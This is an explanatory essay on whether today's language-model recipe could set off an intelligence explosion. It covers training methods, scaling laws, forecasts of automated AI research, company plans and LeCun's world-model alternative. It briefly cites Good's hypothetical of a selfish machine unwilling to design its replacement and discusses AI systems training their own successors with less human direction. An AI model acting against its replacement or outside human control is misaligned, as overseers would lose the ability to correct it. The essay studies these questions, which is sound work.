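# Does the mainstream approach to AI lead to an intelligence explosion, and is there one mainstream approach?

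## What the mainstream approach is and what an intelligence explosion would be

The leading AI companies broadly share one way of building their systems, the mainstream approach. They train a very large neural network to predict text, train it further by trial and error, and then give it tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Many forecasters expect this approach to produce systems that take over most of the work of AI research within a few years. Some expect runaway progress after that, called an intelligence explosion, because each system would help to build a better one.

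Other researchers disagree, for reasons that are easy to confuse. Some think the recipe cannot reach general intelligence. Others deny that the field has a single approach, or expect AI to keep improving AI but never at an explosive pace. A person can hold any one of these views and reject the rest, so it helps to define the recipe and "intelligence explosion" before weighing them.

### The recipe

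A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a parameter, and training adjusts these numbers to improve the network's outputs. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, traces the idea to the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. Today's networks can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and most use an arrangement of units, also called the transformer, that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Developers can change this arrangement and keep the same training process. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a model that combines transformer layers with a different design called Mamba and still goes through the usual stages of training.

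In the first stage, pretraining, developers gather text from the internet and books and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token probability p, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The training procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this across the whole collection. The result is a large language model (LLM). Errors shrink fairly predictably as networks and datasets grow, so developers have kept enlarging both.

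A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. The classic remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides into four stages. First, developers train the model on good example answers. Second, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train another network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a two-point lead means about 88%. Third, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on the examples. Fourth, developers test the result,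 collect its failures and repeat the process.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also uses trial and error, but without human judges. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the same training objective with a different source of reward. A verifier replaces the reward model. It can be, for instance, a program that tests the model's code or compares a mathematical answer with the correct one. NVIDIA's developers had their model make sixteen attempts at each task, in areas including coding, mathematics, web search and computer terminal use. Their algorithm compares the attempts with one another. If four of the sixteen programs pass, training makes the choices in those four more likely and those in the other twelve less likely. If all sixteen fail, the comparison gives no training signal.

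Much recent progress in reasoning and coding comes from this stage. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining. But most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining, and Transformer describes verifiable rewards as refining how the model reasons over that knowledge. One of the main disputes is how far the method extends to tasks without a checkable answer.

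Training on hard problems also teaches models to work at length. A model can write out intermediate steps, or try an approach and abandon it, before answering. NVIDIA's developers allowed about 48,000 tokens per attempt at first and about 64,000 later. Models also work this way in ordinary use, where more computation often produces a better answer. This reasoning doesn't change the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. Whatever a model works out during a task is lost unless someone saves it to a file or uses it in later training. Self-improvement under the mainstream approach therefore happens largely through successor models, which take time to train.

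The last ingredient is the harness, which turns a model into an agent. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, describes an agent as a foundation model plus a harness, working in some environment. The harness is ordinary software that supplies memory, tools and a workflow. To fix a bug, for example, the model outputs a request to open a file, and the harness opens it and returns the contents. The model then proposes an edit and requests a test run, and the cycle continues until the tests pass or the budget runs out. Engineers, or the agent itself, can improve the harness without retraining the model, so the harness can change much faster than the model.

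### Good's argument

The idea that machines might take over their own improvement is much older than the mainstream approach. It comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose central passage Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

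In the abstract of the original paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected the first machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His argument did not require a single approach throughout, or a chain of separate machines. Three years earlier, Good (1962) had imagined that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and had suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

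The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). If a machine is more intelligent than people, he argued, it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. So if people designed the first such machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same holds for the next. Chalmers allowed "within decades" for the step from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman machines. He used a separate term, "speed explosion," for faster machines shortening each round of design, and either kind of explosion could happen without the other.

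This reasoning implies that each machine would improve on the last, but it doesn't establish how fast. If the first machine is 10% better than its designers, the second adds another 5 points, the third 2.5, and so on, then every machine designs a better one, yet the total gain never reaches 20%. The case for an explosion therefore also needs a claim about how large the gains are and how quickly they come, and current authors make that claim in different ways.

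### Three meanings of "explosion"

Good's process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for any process in which AI helps to build better AI. It applies whether people do almost all of the work or none of it, and whether progress takes off, speeds up by a fixed multiple or fizzles out. Recursive self-improvement in this sense has already begun, but that does not establish whether an explosion will follow. Liu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for systems that also improve how they find, test and select improvements.

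*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, co-wrote the paper, as did staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It concentrates on a software-driven explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code without more or better chips. Software improvements can be used in further research almost at once, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

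A second definition of an intelligence explosion comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), who gave it to the 25 researchers they interviewed in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In this definition, AI develops more advanced AI, which develops still more advanced AI, "faster and better than the last time", and capabilities grow exponentially. Past a certain point the process sustains itself and no longer needs people. The wording is a little loose, because steady exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so each round is "faster" only in the sense that the absolute gains get bigger.

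Under exponential growth, a measure of capability rises by a constant percentage per unit of time. Ord calls growth explosive when that percentage itself keeps rising, past any fixed level, so that the curve eventually overtakes every exponential. Some such curves would reach infinity at a finite date and others would not. Ord treats all of them as idealisations that physical limits would cut short.

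The same scenario can be an intelligence explosion under some of these definitions and not others. For example, the efficiency of AI software might double once a year until a company automates most of its research and, over a few months, the doubling time falls to five weeks. It stays there for a year, long enough for about ten doublings or a thousandfold gain, and then progress slows. People still choose the research goals and approve each training run, and the work would stop without them. Chan and colleagues would call this an explosion, since a year's progress at the old pace now takes five weeks. It isn't one under the definition Field and colleagues used, because the process cannot run without people. Under Ord's definition, only the first few months count, because the doubling time is still falling then. Most of the gain comes in the following year, when growth is fast but only exponential.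 Ord finds it quite plausible that research would follow this pattern of speeding up, settling at a fast exponential and eventually leveling off.

Ord also identifies a difficulty for any definition that depends on the shape of growth. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially over the same period. Nobody has shown which scale is the natural one for intelligence, and a curve that grows faster than any exponential on one scale may not do so on another. A definition in calendar time avoids this problem, because the time between one system and a better one is the same on every scale. That is a good reason to use "intelligence explosion" in Chan and colleagues' sense where nothing else is specified. However, their definition requires an estimate of how long the same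 progress would have taken without the acceleration, and Chan and colleagues admit that a precise test remains to be worked out.

### The argument in four premises

With the terms in place, the claim that the mainstream approach leads to an intelligence explosion breaks down into four premises:

1. Present methods will yield AI systems that do most or all of AI research.
2. Those systems will build better successors.
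3. Each gain will speed up the next by more than the remaining problems get harder.
4. Compute, data and time will not become binding limits until the gains are already large.

The difference between "most" and "all" in the opening premise matters a great deal. If AI makes nine tenths of a research project instantaneous and the last tenth takes people as long as before, the project goes only ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. Chan and colleagues list such hard-to-automate tasks as one of four frictions that work against an explosion.

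Liu and colleagues stress that a system can keep producing stronger agents by a fixed procedure without getting any better at producing them. Progress would then continue without compounding. Whether it compounds depends on the third premise. Diminishing returns work against compounding, because a field needs more and more research to sustain the same rate of progress as it uses up the easy ideas. Economists express the balance between compounding and diminishing returns as a single number, the returns to research effort, or r.

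Compute means the hardware on which developers train models and run experiments. A larger automated workforce could have more ideas than it has the compute to test. Time can limit progress even when there is enough compute, because the largest training runs last three months or more, and having more ideas doesn't shorten a run that is already under way. Ord calls the length of one full loop, from a system to the successor it helps to build, the "generation time".

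None of the four premises is about general intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, though authors set the threshold differently. According to Ord, many researchers expect AGI to require roughly human performance on most of the abilities that benchmarks measure. François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new abilities, so a machine with many skills might still score badly. On either view, the claim that the mainstream approach leads to AGI is separate from the claim that it leads to an intelligence explosion.

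An intelligence explosion could happen without AGI. AI research takes place mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, which suits training with verifiable rewards. A system might therefore become excellent at AI research while remaining poor at work whose results are hard to check. Ord argues that even unlimited gains in computing efficiency might leave a system short of human ability in fields that lack a clear way to rate its output. AGI could also arrive without an explosion. Machines that matched people at every task would greatly enlarge the research workforce, but progress might still settle at a modest multiple of its old speed if ideas became harder to find or experiments were delayed by a shortage of chips.

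People in this dispute disagree about the premises. Those who expect present methods to set off an intelligence explosion accept all four, though they are generally less confident about compute and time than about the automation of research. Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion is possible but do not predict one, and they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

People who think general intelligence needs a different approach dispute the opening premise, but often only indirectly. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". That counts against automated AI research only if such research requires human-level AI. Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to co-found Unreasonable Labs, objects more directly that language models alone cannot generate truly new ideas, and wants to combine them with symbolic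 procedures (neurosymbolic AI). If Cao is right, language models alone are limited as researchers. A milder view is that AGI needs a new paradigm, meaning a new shared set of methods, which today's systems might help to find. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer. People who take this view can still accept a weaker version of the premise, in which present methods need only produce systems good enough to help invent their replacement.

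Writers who think AI research has no single mainstream approach question whether "present methods" refers to one thing, and they don't need to take a position on the other three premises. Those who expect self-improvement without an explosion accept that AI will do much of the research and build better successors, but they deny that the gains will outpace the growing difficulty of the research, or that there will be enough compute and time for an explosion. This combination of views was common among the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, while 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

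## The case that present methods lead to an intelligence explosion

People who expect the mainstream approach to set off an intelligence explosion usually believe both that AI improves predictably as developers give general methods more computing power and that AI systems will soon do most AI research themselves. The first belief has more data behind it, but on its own it implies only steady progress, and an explosion depends on automating the research.

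### The belief in scale

The computer scientist Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known statement of the belief in computing power. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that the most effective methods, "by a large margin", are general ones that can use more computation. Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computing has fallen exponentially for decades, yet most researchers worked as if their computers would never get faster. On a fixed computer, the main way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge, such as rules for judging a chess position. This helps at first, but it tends to complicate the program and make it less able to use extra computation, which becomes available in a little more time than a typical research project takes.

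Sutton's examples come from four fields. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, then abandoned them for neural networks that work much better.

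Sutton concluded from these cases that developers should build in methods of discovery, above all search and learning, and leave the discoveries to the machine. He relied on few cases, and he had spent his career on learning, one of the two methods he recommends. His essay only partly supports language models. Pretraining is learning on a huge scale, but from text that people wrote, and Sutton wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is closer to what he wanted, because the model finds its own solutions by trial and error.

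OpenAI had adopted a similar belief by then. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company came to it around 2017, after projects in game playing, robotics and language modelling all kept improving with more compute. OpenAI then sought much more compute than it had planned to use and focused on a few directions that could use it. Pachocki sees the new algorithms developed since largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling".

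### What the scaling laws predict

Sutton's essay says nothing about how much improvement a given amount of computation buys. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured it. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who guided the project, now runs Anthropic. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Then they measured each model's loss, which is its average error, −log p, on text it had not seen. The exact shape of the network made little difference. The ratio of its width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect. Size, data and compute mattered far more, and when developers divided their compute well between model size and data, the loss followed a power law:

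L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the compute used in training, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. A model with a loss of 3, in natural logarithms, typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^−3, or about 5%. With ten times the compute, the loss falls to 2.67 and the typical probability rises to about 7%. Another tenfold increase brings the loss to 2.38 and the probability to about 9%, but this step takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before. Halving the original loss would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times the original compute.

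The scaling law cannot hold forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly and so the loss cannot reach zero. Kaplan and colleagues also found that their equations would contradict one another several orders of magnitude beyond their experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore adds a floor to the formula, so only the loss above the floor shrinks. It also treats the law as a local description of the data, because the exponent differs between experimental settings.

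A small fall in loss can still bring a large gain in ability. If most of the remaining loss comes from text that nobody could predict, a model may be close to the lowest possible loss, and a small step towards it could be a big improvement. Kaplan and colleagues also warned that seemingly sudden changes in what models can do may occur while loss falls smoothly. The length of tasks that models can handle has grown much more dramatically than loss has fallen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that in March 2024 the company's best model could complete, about half the time, software tasks that would take a person about four minutes. Two years later, its best model could do the same with tasks that would take about twelve hours. However, post-training and better harnesses contributed to that growth as well as scale, and no formula connects a given loss to a given task length.

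On their own, scaling laws imply steady gains that require ever more resources. If a company's training compute grew tenfold every two years, the loss would fall by 11% every two years for as long as someone funded the growth. The formula doesn't predict accelerating progress, because in it a model's ability doesn't affect how much compute goes into the next model.

Automated research would create that connection. A training method that needs half the compute for the same result gives researchers the same benefit as doubling their chips. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements currently double training efficiency about every four and a half months. At that rate, software improvements provide the equivalent of ten times the compute in about 15 months. If AI systems made the research ten times faster, the same gain would take six to seven weeks, with no new chips.

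Pachocki calls automated research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". Compute would still drive progress, but some of it would run automated researchers. Sutton's preference for machine discovery over human design fits this view, although his essay doesn't discuss machines that design learning methods.

Advocates don't always acknowledge that the more strongly someone believes progress comes from growing compute, the less they should expect from software alone on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Pachocki himself observes that important algorithmic advances tend to go with access to compute. A believer in scale can therefore accept that AI will automate AI research and still expect the pace of progress to depend on how quickly companies can build data centers.

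### How the loop would work

The most careful recent statement of the case is the paper by Chan and colleagues, published in September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Andrew Barto, who developed much of modern reinforcement learning with Sutton. The paper describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds still better systems.

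Chan and colleagues expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work, because that research is digital and easy to measure, and because a company that automated it would gain a major advantage over its competitors. The companies also understand their own workflows better than anyone else's and have better data on them.

In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) add that AI researchers know their models' strengths and weaknesses and can choose tasks that suit them. The report summarises a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. One participant from a leading AI company had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself. An environment is a set of tasks with a way to score them, so AI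 was helping to produce the material used to train models by reinforcement learning.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 described a similar progression in automation, from help with programming to greater autonomy and eventually to scientific discovery. One of them, a research scientist at a leading AI company, thought a model that is really good at coding is already most of the way to being very good at AI research. This is a strong assumption, because research also involves deciding which code is worth writing.

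Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce from token counts. By their estimate, OpenAI alone could generate about 10^13 tokens a day with the compute it has for running models. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

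The calculation assumes that systems as good as top researchers will cost about as much to run as today's systems, and that the company will use all of its runtime compute for research, leaving none for customers. Even if expert-level work needed ten times as many tokens and the company set aside only a tenth of that compute for research, it could run the equivalent of 200,000 researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) also forecasts effective workforces in the hundreds of thousands.

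The amount of research this workforce would do is much less certain. Thousands of copies of one model may try the same ideas, and they will need compute for experiments as well as for thinking. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that no number of mediocre researchers could replace one exceptional researcher. If so, making the systems more capable would matter more than running more of them.

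The workforce would also grow without new chips, because more efficient software lets a company run more copies on the chips it has. Chan and colleagues expect that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would make the workforce a hundred times larger within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The evidence for this is the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability, which has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A hundredfold drop takes about eight months at the fastest of these rates and a little over two years at the slowest. Cheaper hardware explains part of the price drop, so software alone would take longer.

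Other technologies have improved themselves in this way without exploding, as when better chips power better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because it could take over more and more of the work that people do. A faster chip speeds up the computing in a design project but not the engineers' work. If AI takes over that work too, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger share of the next project.

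To show that the effect could be large, Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if AI had a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. They argue that progress would probably slow dramatically, so adding researchers should speed it up. The comparison shows that research labor matters, but the gain from adding researchers could be much smaller than the loss from removing them. Losing nine tenths of the workforce would halt projects that everyone considers essential, whereas a tenfold increase would partly go into ideas that nobody had thought worth pursuing.

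Software's speed advantage over hardware in the loop depends on the kind of improvement. A company can use a better harness or a cheaper way of running a model almost at once, but a better pretraining method has its full effect only after the next large training run. Chan and colleagues' phrase "almost immediately" therefore applies to only part of the loop, though even a training run of several months is much faster than building a chip factory.

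### What the companies expect and what they stand to gain

The companies that use the mainstream approach also aim to automate their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. OpenAI says it has already met its earlier goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. The intern is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

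Pachocki has "a strong expectation", based on internal results, that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. His essay doesn't include those results, so readers can't evaluate them.

Many of the companies' staff share this expectation. The think tank IFP reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter describing full automation of AI research as close. The signatories wanted the United States government to build the capacity to slow the process through international coordination.

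Anthropic's account is more guarded. It describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the development while people choose the direction and judge the results, and efficiency gains compound. In the third, AI systems design and train their own successors. Anthropic thinks the evidence points towards the second, and it presents full self-improvement as plausible. It also admits that nobody knows whether today's training methods and architectures can produce good research judgment, the ability to choose important problems, tell which results to trust and recognise a dead end. If they can't, Anthropic writes, further progress might require a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer.

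It calls a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same upward curve. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the curves might mislead about abilities that are hard to quantify, such as research judgment. Pachocki notes that current algorithms generally improve these abilities more slowly than easily measured ones.

Anthropic has tried to measure models' research judgment. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction, and asked various Claude models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. These results don't show that the models have better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic had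 chosen moments when people did badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that judgment can improve within the present approach, but the models only had to suggest a single next step in a project that a person had already chosen.

Anthropic also argues that great judgment may not be necessary. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI does all of that and people only choose directions, each person can steer far more research. If choosing directions is 5% of the work and the rest becomes instantaneous, research could run up to 20 times faster, and a year of progress could take less than three weeks. That would be an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, even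 with people still directing the research.

But the speed would stay below that ceiling as long as people made those choices at the same pace. Anthropic has found that human code review slows its work as AI writes more code, and that its staff now have more ideas than they can pursue. Its claim that progress would compound without good machine judgment therefore holds only if people hand over more of the remaining work over time or find faster ways to do it.

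Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) also reports that the companies use the term differently, some for any contribution AI makes to improving models and others only for fully autonomous improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted in the article, points out that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

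Many of the people making the case have a stake in it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its account, so it stood to benefit if investors believed its product would soon multiply its own value. OpenAI also needs investors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that a faster takeoff could be a reason to delay a public share offering, R&D World reports. Pachocki also heads the research program whose success he predicts. Chan's co-authors include Clark, who helped found Anthropic, the economist Anton Korinek, who works partly for Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, who works for Microsoft.

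Hinton, Bengio and Barto don't have the same commercial interest, though they have reputations and public positions to defend. Hinton has been one of the most outspoken people on AI's dangers since he left Google, as Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. Bengio is affiliated with LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. Several of the other authors, including Chan, work at institutes that study AI policy, and those institutes have more reason to exist if the danger is real. The Foundation for American Innovation employs two of the co-authors, so its forecast is not fully independent.

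These interests partly conflict. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if its main competitors verifiably did the same. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common and calls for international coordination, which seems unlikely to attract investors. But safety rules can also protect companies that are already ahead.

Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Commercial interest could explain the difference, but so could the companies' access to unreleased systems that outsiders can't see. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, so the companies' measurements deserve more weight than their expectations.

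### Which steps depend on the present approach

The first premise, that present methods will yield systems that do most or all of AI research, depends entirely on the mainstream approach, because the evidence for it is about particular methods. That evidence is the scaling laws, the success of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and the fact that much of AI research consists of such tasks. If research judgment turned out to need something that neither more text nor more trial and error can supply, the premise would fail in its full form, even if the models wrote code very well.

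The workforce argument is more general. Any AI that runs on ordinary computers can be copied, so the first good artificial researcher could quickly become many. But the estimate of millions is specific to today's models, because it depends on how much compute they need to run. Training a large language model takes a great deal of compute, while running each copy takes little. A different kind of system might need long searches or detailed simulations for every decision. If it used a thousand times as much compute per day of research, the central estimate would fall from 20 million to 20,000. That would still be a large workforce, but a much smaller change from the present.

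Better researchers would build better successors with any AI that could do research, as in I. J. Good's original argument, but how quickly they could do so depends on the AI's design. Under the mainstream approach, producing a successor with better parameters requires a training run, whereas a system that kept learning as it worked could improve continuously. A new approach might therefore produce a faster explosion, or a slower one if it needed bigger experiments. The balance between diminishing returns and a growing workforce could also differ from existing estimates, which come from past research, because a new approach might start with many easy improvements still to be found.

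Chan and colleagues count new paradigms among the software advances that automated research might produce, so on their account the mainstream approach could lead to an intelligence explosion even if another approach replaced it along the way. This makes the case harder to refute, because a critic would have to show that language models can't do enough of the research to help find their replacement, or that the later gains would be too small or too slow. But it also weakens the claim about present methods. If people supplied the decisive idea and the old models only wrote the code, it would be misleading to say that the mainstream approach had led to the explosion.

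### What would count against the case

If several generations of models kept getting better at running experiments but no better at judging which ones to run, that would be evidence against the opening premise. In Anthropic's test, the models would still win only about 20% of the time when the researcher's choice had been good. In OpenAI's records, people would still do nearly all of the high-level planning, which so far makes up a minimal share of what its coding agents produce. Over the six months that OpenAI studied, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If that share stayed high for tasks of the same length while the models improved in other ways, full automation would look further off.

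If AI came to do nearly all the research and training efficiency still doubled every four and a half months, that would be evidence against the claim that each gain speeds up the next, because the larger workforce would be making little difference. Chan and colleagues want companies to report both how much of the research AI does and how fast algorithms become more efficient. More experiments or more code would not by themselves show faster progress. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company notes that its compute had also grown significantly since 2025.

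A deliberate slowdown would also have to be ruled out. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it tightened security. If companies or governments imposed longer pauses, the absence of an explosion would be only weak evidence that one had been impossible.

The hardest problem is deciding when the test has begun, because much of the case concerns what happens after AI research is fully automated. Slow progress while people still do part of the work does not contradict it. Toner and colleagues found that the experts at their workshop held different assumptions about how AI research works, and concluded that new data might not settle their disagreement. Someone who expects an explosion can blame a flat pace on the last tasks that people still do, and a sceptic can attribute a faster pace to a temporary benefit of better tools. The most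 informative evidence would be several successive generations of models built almost entirely by AI, with adequate compute and no deliberate pause. If those generations arrived no faster and improved no more than earlier ones, the case for an explosion from present methods would be much weaker.

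## The case that general intelligence needs a different approach

The argument that present methods will lead to an intelligence explosion depends on language models becoming capable researchers. Several of the best-known people in AI doubt that these models will reach general intelligence, and some have left large companies to build something else. Yann LeCun wants systems that learn by watching the world. Rich Sutton and his former student David Silver want systems that learn from their own experience rather than from human writing. Gary Marcus, François Chollet and others want to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and programs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has to return to basic research but has said little about what it should look for.

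All of them are arguing against an approach that still works. Transformer, which describes their views with some sympathy, finds little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop producing gains. Their case therefore depends on what they think intelligence requires and whether their own methods can supply it.

### World models

A language model can give every possible next token a probability because its vocabulary is finite, typically around a hundred thousand tokens. Video has far too many possible frames to list. Even for color images 256 pixels wide and 256 high, the number of possibilities has more than 470,000 digits. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika, LeCun argues that nobody knows how to spread probabilities over so many possibilities, and that much of the detail is unpredictable anyway. A physicist can predict the pressure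 of a gas from its temperature and volume while ignoring where each molecule is. LeCun thinks that finding a description that leaves out whatever is unpredictable is the root of both intelligence and science.

LeCun also argues that a pure language model can't plan by comparing the likely results of different actions, because it has no world model, a learned internal model that predicts how a situation will change and what actions will do. He adds that a language model depends on training for the kinds of question people ask. There are always many unusual questions, so a system that seemed brilliant can fail on a slight variation of a familiar one. LeCun acknowledges that some systems now generate many answers and pick the best, but he calls this "a very primitive form" of search and thinks the search should take place among abstract representations instead of words.

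His criticism applies more to purely pretrained models than to current ones. Models trained on tasks whose results can be checked do try an approach, drop it when it fails and start again, although they do this in words.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which has two neural networks. An encoder, E, turns an observation into a list of numbers called a representation. A predictor, P, estimates the representation of what comes next. For an observation x, an action a and the observation y that follows, training reduces the error

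‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

which is the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one. The system never has to reproduce a pixel. If nothing in x helps to predict where each leaf on a tree will be, leaving the leaves out of the representation lowers the error.

This rule alone allows a useless solution called collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same numbers for every image and the predictor is always right. In *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-authored, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) prevent this by adding a second term to the error that pushes the representations to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. The model has only 15 million parameters and trains on a single processor in a few hours. On a range of control tasks, it plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks.

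A much larger version, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), has controlled real robots. The researchers first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had a predictor estimate the representations of the hidden parts. To prevent collapse, they compared its estimates with the output of a slowly changing copy of the encoder. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, together with a record of the arm's movements, so that it learned how each movement changes the scene. They didn't label the videos with the arm's task or whether it had succeeded.

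Researchers set a task by showing the system a picture of the result they want, such as a cup in a new place. The system samples hundreds of possible movements, predicts the representation each would lead to, and keeps the movements whose predicted representations are closest to that of the goal picture. It then samples new movements similar to the best ones, ten times over, and the arm makes the resulting movement. The camera then takes a new picture and the planning starts again.

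Assran and colleagues tried this in two laboratories whose robots had contributed nothing to the training data, with 20 attempts at each task. The arm always reached a given position. It picked up a cup in 65% of attempts, compared with 15% for Octo, a robot model trained by imitation. The scores were 25% and 0% for picking up a box, 80% and 15% for moving a cup to a new place, and 65% and 10% for moving a box. Moving a cup includes picking it up, so the arm's higher score on the harder task is probably noise from the small number of attempts, but the gap between the two systems is too large to dismiss as noise.

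Predicting representations was also faster than predicting pixels. A planner based on Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and it never picked up the cup.

The tasks were short, and the researchers helped the system a lot. When the arm had to move an object, they supplied pictures of two intermediate steps, and the system switched from one goal to the next on a fixed schedule. They also tried various camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Longer plans are harder, because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. V-JEPA 2 lacks the hierarchy of models that LeCun proposes as a remedy, in which the higher levels make vaguer predictions over longer periods.

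V-JEPA 2 is closer to the mainstream approach than LeCun's rhetoric suggests. Its networks are transformers, and they improved when the researchers used more parameters, more video, longer training and higher resolution. LeCun objects mainly to what mainstream networks predict and what they learn from, and much less to scale.

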